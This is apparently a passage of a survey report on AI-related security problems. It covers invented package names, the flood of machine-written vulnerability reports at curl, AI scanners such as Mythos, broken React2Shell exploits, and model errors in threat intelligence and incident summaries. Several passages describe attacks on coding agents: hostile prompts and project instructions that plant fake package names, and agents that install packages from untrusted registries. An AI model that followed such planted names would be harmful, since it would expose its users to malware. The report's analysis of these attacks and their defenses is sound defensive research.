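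An invented package name can also spread without an attacker. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, registered the unused npm name react-codeshift, apparently a blend of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The name had first appeared in a batch of 47 "skills" (instructions for coding agents) that a language model had written, and agents had since been trying to run the package. When an agent installs packages on its own, no one has a chance to notice an unfamiliar name.

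### Names that keep coming back

The standard study of the problem, *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. The researchers identified the packages each sample needed, mostly by asking the model, and compared the names with lists from PyPI and npm. On average, 5.2% of package references from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models were to packages that did not exist. The commercial models were all from OpenAI, and the open ones were small by today's standards. In total, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

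The researchers then reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. In 43% of cases the same name came back in all ten runs, and in 39% it never came back. If every name had a 50% chance of recurring in each run, only about one in a thousand would have come back every time. Models therefore seem to produce two kinds of invented names, some that appear by accident and some that a given prompt reliably produces.

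Invented package names that a model repeats reliably are much more useful to an attacker. Suppose 1,000 developers ask a question that a model always answers with the same invented name. An attacker who asks the question once learns the name and can reach all 1,000 by publishing a package under it. If the model invented a different name each time, the attacker's package would probably never reach anyone. However, the 2024 test used identical prompts, and developers who word a question differently may get other names.

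When a model consistently invents the same package name, comparing two of its answers doesn't expose the error, because both contain that name. Making the model's output more repeatable doesn't eliminate invented names either. Lowering the temperature reduced their number somewhat, but blocking unlikely tokens didn't help, which suggests that an invented name is often the model's most probable choice.

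### The same questions in 2026

In April 2026, Churilov put the 2024 questions to five newer models and got 199,840 answers. Version 4 of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all the earlier figures. The first two columns of numbers show the share of package mentions that were invented, and the last shows the share of answers with at least one invented name.

| Model | Versions 1–3 | Version 4 | Answers affected, version 4 |
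|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.6% | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.1% | 5.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per answer, mainly because it gave no usable code for 32% of the questions.

These rates are about the same as those of OpenAI's models in 2024, so two years of progress in writing code seem to have done little to reduce invented package names. The comparison is rough because Churilov took package names from the code itself, while Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models for them. The 2024 questions had also been public for over a year, and if they were in the new models' training data, the new rates may be too low. None of the five models could look anything up, and none is among the strongest available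 today.

DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model, did about as well as the others. It is far larger than the open models of 2024, so its result doesn't show that open models in general have caught up. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found that small open models still invented between 16% and 48% of the packages they recommended.

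All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These are fewer than 5% of the 2,282 invented names in the study, but they account for 42% of all mentions of invented names. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of every model in the test. Churilov suggests that the models learned these names from the same tutorials and documentation, which often call a package by an informal name. Attackers can't register all of the names, because four belong to a section of npm that only the Ember project can use, and PyPI's rules block others.

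### How live registries corrected the count

The first three versions of Churilov's paper compared names with package lists from 2025. They wrongly counted a name as invented if someone had published the package after the list was made but before the model mentioned it.

For version 4, Churilov checked every name against the live registries in two ways on each of two days in November 2026. A name counted as missing only if all four checks agreed. But a package that existed in November may not have existed when the model answered in April, so Churilov also compared the package's creation date with the time of the answer. If the package was newer, the model had invented the name and someone had registered it later.

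A larger error came from looking up the wrong name. Python programmers install a package called PyYAML but load it with the line `import yaml`. A model that writes this line is correct, even if a search for a package called "yaml" finds nothing. Churilov removed 296 of the 1,394 mentions counted as invented for Claude Haiku 4.5, leaving 1,098. Of those removed, 189 were correct import names like this one, 51 belonged to packages that already existed, and 44 were names that no registry would accept. The list of names that all five models invented shrank from a reported 127 to 104.

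Djire and colleagues found a related error in how researchers measure invented packages. Python comes with modules such as `math`, which are not on PyPI because nobody needs to install them. Counting these as invented raised the measured rate for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov's earlier versions did not make this mistake.

### How often someone registers an invented name

On April 30, 2026, Churilov accidentally published the list of names that all five models had invented, and it stayed online until November. This made it possible to test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. Within about six months, someone had registered one of the 104 published names (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 others (1.1%).

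Publishing the list had no visible effect, but the test could reliably detect only a large increase, from 1% to about 10%. An archive containing the list was downloaded only 20 times, so few attackers may have seen it.

At least one of the 25 new packages contained malware, which npm removed. One of the others was empty and another was labeled as a placeholder. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the remaining 22, and some of their publishers may be researchers or defenders who wanted to keep attackers from taking the names.

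The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware. Churilov left these out of the rates for invented names because packages with those names had once existed. Thirteen were on npm, which replaced the malware with harmless placeholders that should stop attackers from taking the names again. The other ten were on PyPI, which no longer has the packages. A developer who had followed one of these suggestions while the malware was available could have installed it.

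### Why existence does not make a package safe

A registry lookup catches an invented package name only as long as nobody has registered it. Once an attacker registers the name, a tool that checks only whether a package exists will approve it. Spracklen and colleagues rejected simple lookups as a defense for this reason.

Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, added a second check. Their software looks for the package on PyPI and then examines details such as the number of maintainers and whether the page links to GitHub. In tests with two Llama models, it flagged 179 package mentions, and about half of those names existed on PyPI. Raj and Sahu conclude that a lookup alone would have missed half the problem.

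That conclusion probably goes too far. Of the 90 flags on existing packages, 54 were for six names, such as "pil" and "skimage", that programmers correctly use to import well-known packages but that differ from the packages' install names. If the model wrote `import PIL`, the code was right, and only someone who typed `pip install pil` would get the wrong package. An attacker can also manipulate the second check by adding maintainers and a GitHub link to a malicious package.

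A stricter defense is to allow only packages from an approved list. Someone has to keep the list up to date, and it will block legitimate packages that nobody has reviewed yet.

### Defenses while the model writes

In August 2026 Djire and colleagues compared seven ways to reduce invented package names without retraining the model. They asked eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to recommend packages in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. They also tried hostile prompts, which told the model to install a nonexistent package. The table shows the average share of invented packages across all models and languages.

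| Method | How it works | Ordinary prompts | Hostile prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Normal random sampling | 30% | 73% |
| Retrieval | Adds information on real packages to the prompt | 18% | 59% |
| Temperature zero | Always picks the most probable token | 26% | 75% |
| Self-refinement | The model reviews and revises its answer | 26% | 60% |
| Nudging | A second model supplies tokens when the first is unsure | 27% | 74% |
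| Contrastive decoding | Favors tokens that a weaker model finds less likely | 30% | 75% |
| Selective layer contrast (ALCD) | Applies the method below only at uncertain points | 34% | 81% |
| Layer contrast (DoLa) | Favors tokens that gain probability in the model's later layers | 38% | 85% |

Retrieval worked best overall. It cut the average rate for Rust from 38% to 13%, but raised the rate for JavaScript from 23% to 36%. Djire and colleagues suspect that a problem with their npm index or its settings caused the increase. Nudging was the most dependable method for JavaScript, but it made both DeepSeek models much worse.

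The figures for temperature zero look doubtful. For two of the eight models, they match the results of normal sampling to the decimal in all four languages, which is very unlikely if the settings differed.

None of the methods worked well against hostile prompts. Even with retrieval, more than half of the packages were invented. An agent faces a similar problem in real use when it reads a false package name in a project's instructions. Methods that only change how the model picks tokens can't help much here, because the false name in the prompt makes the model more likely to produce that name, and nothing checks whether the package exists.

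Each defense also has drawbacks. Retrieval needs a current index, which an attacker could contaminate. Self-refinement takes up to five extra passes, and it increased the number of invented references when the models wrote whole programs instead of lists of packages. Nudging sometimes broke the code, and 29% of one DeepSeek model's Rust programs had syntax errors.

Retraining can reduce invented package names further, but with a greater loss of coding ability. In 2024 Spracklen and colleagues retrained a small DeepSeek model on answers that contained only real packages. Its rate of invented names fell from 16% to 2.7%, but the share of problems it solved on a standard coding test fell from 51% to 25%.

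Asking a model for a new answer often fails to correct an invented package name. When Raj and Sahu's software flagged a package, it asked the model again at a higher temperature, which solved the problem in 28 of 114 cases. Passing the remaining cases to a larger Llama model solved 14 of 85. Related models may tend to invent the same names. Some of the failures were also probably false alarms about correct import names, which no new answer would fix.

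*PackMonitor* and similar tools that watch package names during generation address only part of the risk for coding agents. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* reports that agents were much better at noticing suspicious names than suspicious sources, and almost always installed packages from untrusted registries. The same models recognized the attacks when asked about them. A short security instruction, combined with a deterministic check of each package's name, source and version before installation, prevented most of the attacks that had succeeded.

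## False vulnerability reports and exploits that do not work

Invented vulnerability reports take much longer to expose than invented package names. Maintainers, the people who look after open-source software, do most of the work of checking them. Defenders face a related problem with exploits, code that attacks a known vulnerability, because an exploit that doesn't work can make an unsafe system look safe.

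### Minutes to write, hours to refute

The curl project has documented its experience with false vulnerability reports in unusual detail. Its software transfers data over networks and has tens of billions of installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl almost thirty years ago and still leads its development, writes regularly about these reports.

*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk by Stenberg, describes a May 2025 report of a "novel exploit" in curl's handling of HTTP/3, the latest version of the protocol that carries web pages. The report included a proof of concept, setup instructions and output from a debugger, a tool for watching a program run step by step. The function that supposedly contained the flaw did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg said he wasted far too much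 time on the report.

Searching the code for the function's name would have quickly raised doubts about the report. But a maintainer can't safely reject a report over one wrong name, since the reporter may have misnamed a real function or tested an older version. Refuting a claim means ruling out every way it might still be true, whereas one working demonstration is enough to confirm a flaw. Asking the reporter for clarification often doesn't help. Stenberg described getting an apology and a revised claim, apparently written by the same model and passed along by the human.

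The reporter risks very little. curl used to pay a bounty of between $500 and $10,000 for each confirmed vulnerability. In an invented example, a report takes five minutes to produce and has a 1% chance of earning $500, so the reporter makes $5 per report on average, or $60 an hour. If each false report in this example takes two hours to refute, curl's maintainers spend 198 hours on the 99 false reports that accompany one real one. The potential earnings could explain why someone keeps sending reports that are almost always wrong. Stenberg also thinks that many senders mean well and believe that a model asked to find a security problem will find one.

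### How curl stopped paying for reports

The bounty began in April 2019 on HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports. It led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in payments, but the share of invalid reports started to climb in late 2024. In early 2026, Stenberg estimated that the share of reports describing a real security flaw had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30.

Stenberg first tried to discourage junk reports while keeping curl's bug bounty. He added a question about AI use to the submission form, but people stopped admitting they used it after three or four reports. Bans failed because a banned user could open a new account the next day. Publicly shaming the senders worked a little. Stenberg then announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that payments would stop on January 31.

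It is hard to tell what ending the bounty achieved, because curl moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. On February 4 Stenberg wrote that ending the bounty might not make much difference. Three weeks later, in *curl security moves again* (2026), he reported that the flow of submissions had "dried out substantially" and wondered whether the move to GitHub was part of the reason. GitHub lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish invalid reports and label them as such. curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards.

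Money can't be the only motive for sending such reports. After Stenberg's talk, an audience member said their project had never paid a bounty but had still seen security reports increase by 600%.

### Better reports, and more of them

The reports improved in March 2026. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that "AI slop", his term for worthless machine-written reports, was no longer a problem. About 15% to 16% of reports now described confirmed vulnerabilities, roughly the same share as before the flood began, and a larger share than before described some other real bug. The number of reports had also doubled compared with 2025. In a social media poll that Stenberg called unscientific, people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they saw the same trend. Most of these projects had presumably not canceled a bounty recently, so better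 models and tools probably explain more of the improvement than curl's decision to stop paying.

Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports were "practically gone" by October. He now objects when people advise him to ignore AI-written reports, because the reports usually point to actual problems.

The higher share of real vulnerabilities did not mean less work. In 2025, curl received very roughly 50 reports every 100 days, about two of which were real vulnerabilities. In spring 2026, it received at least 100 every 100 days, about 15 of them real vulnerabilities, so the number that were not rose from about 48 to about 85. Stenberg says about 43% of reports were "just a bug" for much of 2026, which leaves around 42 in neither group, some of them duplicates of earlier reports. The number of reports that led to no fix may therefore have barely fallen since 2025, although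 few of them are now invented.

A real vulnerability also takes more work than a false one. In a post from May 2026, Stenberg lists the steps: verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, find out which version introduced the flaw, write a public advisory and discuss all of this with the reporter and the team. He was spending almost all his days on such reports and worried about his colleagues' health. The project refused all vulnerability reports throughout July.

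The pause was a relief but did not solve the problem. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg announced that from October 26, people should post reports of low and medium severity publicly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess them. Over 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity. The change gives attackers a little more time to exploit minor flaws before users get the fix. The team had considered dismissing low-severity reports altogether, but under the CVE catalog's appeals process, someone else would register any real flaw that curl refused to register.

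### The bugs that AI tools found in curl

Stenberg has also praised AI tools throughout this period. By February 2026 they had helped him find more than 100 bugs that compilers, static analysis, fuzzing and human audits had missed. By May they had led to between 200 and 300 fixes, mostly from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security. Probably a dozen or more of these bugs received CVE numbers.

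Some of these bugs are the kind that rule-based scanners rarely catch. A language model can detect that a comment does not match what the code does, or that curl's code makes a wrong assumption about what an outside library returns. It can also check the code against a protocol's published standard. Stenberg was less impressed by the patches that came with the findings. In February he said they were never good, but in November he said a few were almost exactly right.

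The same technology produced both the junk and the useful findings. Stenberg attributed the difference to the user. In his view, someone who asks a model for a flaw and forwards the answer unchecked gets nonsense, while a skilled person with a good tool gets results.

### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, one real

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, saying the model was so good at finding security flaws that only selected organizations would get access at first, through a program called Project Glasswing. Stenberg signed a contract for access and waited for weeks, then accepted when someone who already had access offered to run a scan for him. He describes the result in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*.

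The report, which arrived in May, covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". According to its method note, copies of the model read the files in parallel and the main session then checked each candidate against the source code, so "confirmed" meant only that a model had checked the finding a second time. curl's security team spent several hours on the five findings and disagreed with the report about four of them.

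| The team's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Low-severity vulnerability | 1 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 |
| False positive (behavior that curl's documentation describes) | 3 |

The three false positives show that a model can't determine from code alone whether a flaw is a vulnerability. Suppose a library's documentation forbids two parts of a program from using the same connection at once. A model may correctly find that doing so corrupts memory. Whether this is a vulnerability depends on who is responsible for preventing it, and according to the documentation, that is the developer who uses the library. Stenberg advises people who report flaws that a documented problem probably isn't a vulnerability.

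A model could avoid some of these errors by reading the documentation. The line between a bug and a vulnerability is harder to draw, because it depends on how people use the software and how much risk the project accepts. Experts hesitate over it too. In *Daniel's week* (April 18, 2026), a letter to curl's mailing list, Stenberg mentions confirming a vulnerability on a Friday afternoon and then deciding it was just a bug.

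The scan also produced about twenty findings that the model classified as ordinary bugs, and almost none were false. Mythos apparently analyzed the code well, and its errors were mainly about which bugs were security problems.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing, since earlier AI tools had led to more fixes in curl. He acknowledged that this comparison isn't quite fair, because those tools came first and had easier bugs to find. A June review with a competitor's technology had a similar result. An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl, presumably with OpenAI's models, and reported 22 issues. As of *Daniel's week* (June 12, 2026), the curl team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

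Then, on September 15, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023, which the company's new OSS Scanner had found. Like Heelan's kernel flaws, it came from a program using memory after freeing it. A malicious server could use the flaw to run code on a computer that was uploading data to the server, but the attack needed so many conditions that a crash was more likely. The report included a complete test environment that reproduced the attack. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. The Mythos scan in May had found no memory-safety flaws, so it missed this one if the flaw was already in the code.

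### Forty-five findings in one email

*Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) describes OSS Scanner as a free service that scans open-source projects with Mythos and other Claude models. One of curl's maintainers enrolled the project in late October. On November 5 an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low, plus 23 ordinary bugs. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the team's verdicts on the 45. The table compares these verdicts with the Mythos scan and other reports from 2026.

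| Source of the claims | Confirmed vulnerability | Ordinary bug | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos scan, May (5) | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| OSS Scanner, November (45) | 11% | 80% | 9% |
| Other reports in 2026, roughly | 15% | 43% | 42% |

Of the 45 findings, 41 identified something worth fixing, and the curl developers had dealt with 30 of those by November 18. Only one finding was completely wrong. It had the problem backwards, and a maintainer who applied its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it reported.

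The share of confirmed vulnerabilities is low partly because the curl project began to classify far-fetched problems as bugs during the fall. Some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities in spring. Many AI-written reports describe combinations of options that no real application is likely to use. Stenberg sees little benefit in publishing a security advisory for those, since everyone who uses curl would then have to react to it. The precision of a scanner therefore depends on how a project separates bugs from vulnerabilities, even if the code and the findings stay the same.

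### Google's pause

Google runs a bug bounty for the open-source software it publishes, including the programming language Go. On October 1, 2026, it stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in these products. Google attributed the decision to a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Google still considers reports received before October 1, and it may accept some product reports through its bounty for cloud services.

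The statement gives no percentage and calls the submissions "automated" without mentioning AI. A connection to AI is still likely, because Google had warned in March of a surge of AI-generated reports that included hallucinated bugs and problems with little impact (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*).

Google's experience seems to contradict Stenberg's. That same month, he wrote that invented reports had almost disappeared. One possible reason for the difference is that Google was still paying and curl wasn't. Another is that "not valid" can cover real but trivial bugs. By that standard, 89% of the OSS Scanner findings in curl were invalid, although most correctly described the code. Without a breakdown of the rejected reports, nobody outside Google can tell how many were invented.

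### The queue behind confirmed findings

Even when a reported vulnerability is real, someone still has to fix it. Anthropic publishes a dashboard of its models' findings in open-source software and a separate ledger of individual findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the dashboard's figures for November 2.

| Stage | Number |
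|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Candidates that external reviewers checked | 6,376 |
| Valid, according to those reviewers | 6,009 |
| Ledger entries marked as disclosed | 5,087 |
| Ledger entries marked as fixed | 217 |

VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, criticizes these numbers in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It emphasizes that Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared the review with Anthropic's dashboard and judged the criticism partly sound and partly a misreading. For example, VulnCheck calls all 37,966 candidates "reported findings", but external reviewers had checked only 17% of them, and Anthropic had disclosed fewer still. The public figures also leave out flaws that companies such as Microsoft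 find with Mythos in their own products and fix quietly.

Even so, only about 4% of the disclosed findings were marked as fixed by November. That figure is somewhat unfair to the maintainers, because they had received more than half of the reports in the previous two months. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 2,096 disclosed findings in early September, of which 202 were fixed. The number fixed by November is about a tenth of the number that maintainers had received by early September. The ledger can also be out of date, since Anthropic did not update it between late May and the start of September.

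Duplicates also take up time. The ledger listed two in early September and 1,654 two months later. VulnCheck puts the later figure at 4.4% of all findings, but it is about 23% of the ledger's 7,349 entries.

Anthropic's rate of valid findings was 94.2%, while curl's was 11%. These figures are compatible if the external reviewers counted every real defect as valid, because 91% of the scanner's findings in curl were real defects. The 94.2% covers only the candidates that reviewers have checked. If they checked the most promising ones first, the remaining 31,590 will contain a higher share of false positives.

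### React2Shell and false reassurance

A false report wastes the time of the person who reads it. An exploit that doesn't work can do more harm, because defenders use exploits to test whether their own systems are vulnerable.

On December 3, 2025, the developers of React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, disclosed a flaw that became known as React2Shell. It let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in, and it received the maximum severity score of 10. Within hours, someone published the first supposed exploit, which did not work, according to Datadog's *CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell)* (2025). Datadog, which monitors its customers' servers, saw scans for the flaw from about 10 p.m. UTC that evening, and the earliest attempts used the broken exploit. After working exploits appeared on December 4, the scanners switched to those.

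Anyone who tested their own server with the broken exploit on the first evening saw the attack fail. It would have failed on patched and vulnerable servers alike, so the test could not show whether the server was vulnerable, and repeating it would not have helped.

Many more exploits followed. Trend Micro's *CVE-2025-55182* counted about 145 and found that most did not trigger the vulnerability. Baines's *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub* reports that VulnCheck reviewed each exploit by hand and had approved 128 and blocked 127 by noon on December 10. The two companies evidently used different collections and standards. VulnCheck also approves tools that only detect a flaw or leak information through it. Many of the exploits were copies or variations of a few originals.

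Suppose 100 teams each have one server, half of the servers are vulnerable, and each team tests its server with one of VulnCheck's 255 exploits, picked at random. About half of the exploits work, so about 25 of the 50 vulnerable servers are correctly identified. The other 75 teams see nothing happen, and about a third of them have a vulnerable server that they may now believe is safe. In practice, most teams would choose a well-known exploit, and the best-known ones worked. The danger was therefore greatest on the first day, when no working exploit was public and teams most urgently wanted an answer. A team could get a more dependable answer then by comparing its installed version of React with the list of vulnerable versions.

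Trend Micro warns that a fake scanner can report "not vulnerable" for a vulnerable system, and that fake tools may steal passwords or install malware on their users' computers. Neither Trend Micro nor the other two companies names an organization that a broken exploit misled, so this harm is plausible but nobody has measured it.

Broken exploits can also weaken the rules that detect attacks. In *The PoC Pollution Problem* (2025), h0wdy and hrbrmstr, two pseudonymous researchers at the security company GreyNoise, explain that they study public exploits to learn what attacks look like in network traffic, then write rules to match them. If an exploit sends its request to the wrong address on the server, a rule based on it misses real attacks. h0wdy found two such cases in two days, both involving Cisco products. One, an exploit on GitHub, targeted a different address from the one in the original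 research. The other was traffic from an actual attack attempt, with a script that could not have run. Checking with experts at other companies settled both cases. Without their help, the first might have taken a whole day to resolve.

Many public exploits for React2Shell contained the same word, and some defenders assumed that a firewall rule blocking it would protect them. Trend Micro points out that the shortest working exploit doesn't contain that word.

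### How much of this came from AI

A model certainly produced the Mythos and OSS Scanner findings, but people mostly inferred AI authorship of the other material from its style. Stenberg recognizes AI-written reports by their politeness, perfect English, capitalized titles, lists of three points and length. In October he wrote that all of the hundreds of reports from recent months had involved AI to some extent. He has read more than a thousand vulnerability reports, so his judgment deserves weight, but he has no way to verify it for most of them. His judgment also gives little indication of how much of the work the model did, since a reporter may find a flaw by hand and use a model only to write it up.

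The evidence is weaker for React2Shell. Baines calls the first wave of exploits "almost entirely useless AI-generated" but does not explain how VulnCheck established this. Datadog says some of the exploits were visibly AI-generated but gives no number. Trend Micro does not attribute the broken exploits to AI, though it sees signs of AI in a script that one attacker used after breaking in.

GreyNoise's researchers look for signs such as polished documentation next to code that fails, mixed programming styles, and several similar projects that appear within hours of each other. A person copying hurriedly from several sources could leave most of the same signs. Showing that language models made the problem worse would require comparing the share of broken exploits for React2Shell with the share for a similarly famous vulnerability from before 2023, and none of these companies published such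 a comparison.

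## Errors and overconfidence in threat intelligence and alert handling

Security teams also use language models to read and judge text about attacks. A model may read a report and extract the attackers' name, their techniques and the CVE numbers of the vulnerabilities they exploited. It may also decide whether an alert points to a real attack, or write the final summary of an incident. Mistakes in this work seldom cause a visible failure, because a wrong CVE number in a database looks like a right one and a wrongly closed alert looks like any other closed alert.

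As models improve, a larger share of their remaining failures is hard to see, because a user notices when a model gives up but may not notice a wrong answer. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, asked 11 models 229 questions about recorded incidents. GPT-4o, from 2024, gave up on 26% of the questions and answered 19% wrongly. GPT-5 gave up on only 0.4% and answered 15% wrongly. GPT-5 failed far less often, but about three quarters of its failures were wrong answers, compared with less than half for GPT-4o.

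### Extracting facts from threat reports

Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2, all from 2024 and now obsolete) on 350 real reports about attacks between 2008 and 2020. Earlier studies had reported a precision of 83% to 89%, but on texts of 18 to 106 words. The real reports averaged about 3,000 words, and long reports often also mention other groups and older attacks. The table gives the range of the models' scores when the prompt contained instructions but no examples.

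| What the model had to extract | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker group | 87–89% | 87–89% |
| Campaign (group and start date) | 72–77% | 72–77% |
| Exploited vulnerabilities (CVE numbers) | 67–72% | 87–90% |
| Method of attack, such as a phishing link | 53–68% | 74–83% |

About three in ten of the CVE numbers that the models extracted were wrong, and the models missed at least one in ten of the right ones. Mezzi and colleagues conclude that adding examples or training the models on similar reports helps little, but their results are more mixed. Training lowered every model's scores for groups and campaigns but raised Gemini's precision on attack methods from 68% to 89%.

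The researchers also gave the models the name and description of an attacker group and asked for facts from memory, as an analyst might ask a chatbot. The models named only 6% to 17% of the vulnerabilities the group had exploited, and at least 79% of the CVE numbers they gave were wrong.

To measure consistency, Mezzi and colleagues repeated each task ten times at temperature zero with the same seed, and calculated how much the average scores might vary. The ranges were at most two percentage points wide for extraction and six for questions answered from memory. The researchers call the models inconsistent, but these ranges are narrow and describe only the overall scores. Two runs can have the same score but different wrong answers, just as code scans with similar totals can contain different findings. The study therefore doesn't show how often an analyst would get a different answer about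 the same report.

### Real names in the wrong place

In October 2026, Qian (*From Unreliable to Usable*) tested three newer models on the same reports: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and the more powerful GPT-6.1-Sol. The models found 86% to 90% of the relevant CVE numbers, but only 6% to 7% of the numbers they listed were correct. GLM-5.3-Flash listed about 15 per report, while the answer key never had more than two. Qian's scoring counted every extra mention as an error, so these figures can't show whether models have improved since the study by Mezzi and colleagues.

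Qian's more useful result is that most errors were names that appeared in the report but had nothing to do with the attack in question. In a sample of 360 extracted items, weighted to represent the full output, about 66% were background mentions of this kind, 20% were relevant but missing from the answer key, 10% were correct, and only 1.2% had no support in the text. Other language models labeled the items, so the exact shares are uncertain, but a simple text search found over 99% of the wrong CVE numbers in the report, which supports the main point. Looking up a name exposes an invented software package, but it would not reveal these errors.

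Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, studied a wider range of tasks, from identifying attackers to recommending patches. They sorted the failures into three categories and compared general models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with models specialized for security.

| Category | What goes wrong | General models | Security models |
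|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | The model connects things that merely appear together | 20.4% | 11.6% |
| Contradictory knowledge | Sources disagree, or some are out of date | 35.9% | 26.4% |
| Constrained generalization | The model applies familiar patterns to a new kind of attack | 33.7% | 31.1% |

In one case of spurious correlation, a Microsoft bulletin listed many vulnerabilities and a threat report said that attackers had used one of them, PrintNightmare, but GPT-5 concluded that they had used all of them. Contradictory sources caused an error about the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange servers. Some advisories said that patching solved the problem, while others warned that the attackers' backdoors remained on patched servers, and a model wrongly treated the patch as sufficient. In the third category, a model expected the 2023 attack on MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to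 resemble ordinary ransomware with a single victim, and it underestimated how far the damage would spread through suppliers.

The failure categories are more useful than the rates. The percentages are shares of all test cases, and one case can fall into several categories, so the share of cases in which general models failed in at least one of these ways could be anywhere from 36% to 90%. The test cases also included SWE-Bench, a benchmark for fixing ordinary software bugs. For tasks without a fixed answer, the researchers identified failures mainly by how closely the output matched a reference text, and people inspected less than 2% of the cases.

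Specialized training seems to help least with new attacks. The security models had a higher failure rate than the general ones in the subcategory for patterns a model had never seen (28% compared with 22%). Meng and colleagues then filtered the sources the models received and added rules to the prompts, such as to prefer recent evidence. For general models, failures from conflicting reports fell from 25% to 4%, and failures on unseen patterns from 22% to 8%. The researchers designed these measures after studying failures in the same data, so the gains may be smaller on other data.

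### Incident summaries at Google

When Google's analysts finish investigating an incident, they write a short summary for auditors, lawyers and the people affected. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could write these summaries, with 18 of the company's analysts and 50 real incidents. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, the record of each incident without the final summary. The analysts preferred the original human summary in 61% of 211 comparisons.

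They complained of missing details in the model's summary in 35% of comparisons and of factual errors in 42%. Some errors were minor, such as presenting an incident's codename as the name of the malware. Others affected the conclusion. One summary suggested that a security tool had blocked some malware before it could run, although the malware's first stage had run. Another said that a project's owner was "working to improve security measures", which appeared nowhere in the record, and someone who read only the summary would have no reason to doubt it.

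Human summaries also left out details. In 41% of comparisons, analysts praised the model's summary for its details, many of which the human summary lacked. The model's clear disadvantage was accuracy, since analysts criticized the facts in human summaries in only 4% of comparisons.

The analysts then edited 75 of the model's drafts. They corrected facts in at least 59% of them and changed 27% of the text in a typical draft. Two other analysts compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries and preferred the edited drafts in 77% of 150 comparisons. This does not show that the model caused the improvement, because analysts had written the originals during real incidents, perhaps in a hurry, while the edited versions came from a study that listed what a good summary should contain. Participants also wrote 67 summaries from scratch under the same conditions. These would have made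 a fairer comparison, but the final evaluation didn't include them.

Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 13 analysts who answered a survey, seven preferred to start from a draft and five to write alone. The main complaint was having to check facts. One analyst also valued writing summaries as a chance to make sure the investigation had followed every lead.

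Newer systems still leave out relevant facts. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an incident-response agent built by Amazon Web Services. The agent recognized 97% of real attacks but reported only 42% of the facts that an investigator should have found beyond the alert. The scoring compared wording, so it may have missed some facts that the agent phrased differently.

### Confidence calibration

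Analysts would have much less to check if they could skip the answers a model gives with high confidence. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a model that gives 100 answers with 90% confidence is well calibrated if 90 are correct, but overconfident by 20 percentage points if only 70 are.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and take a weighted average:

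$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\right|$$

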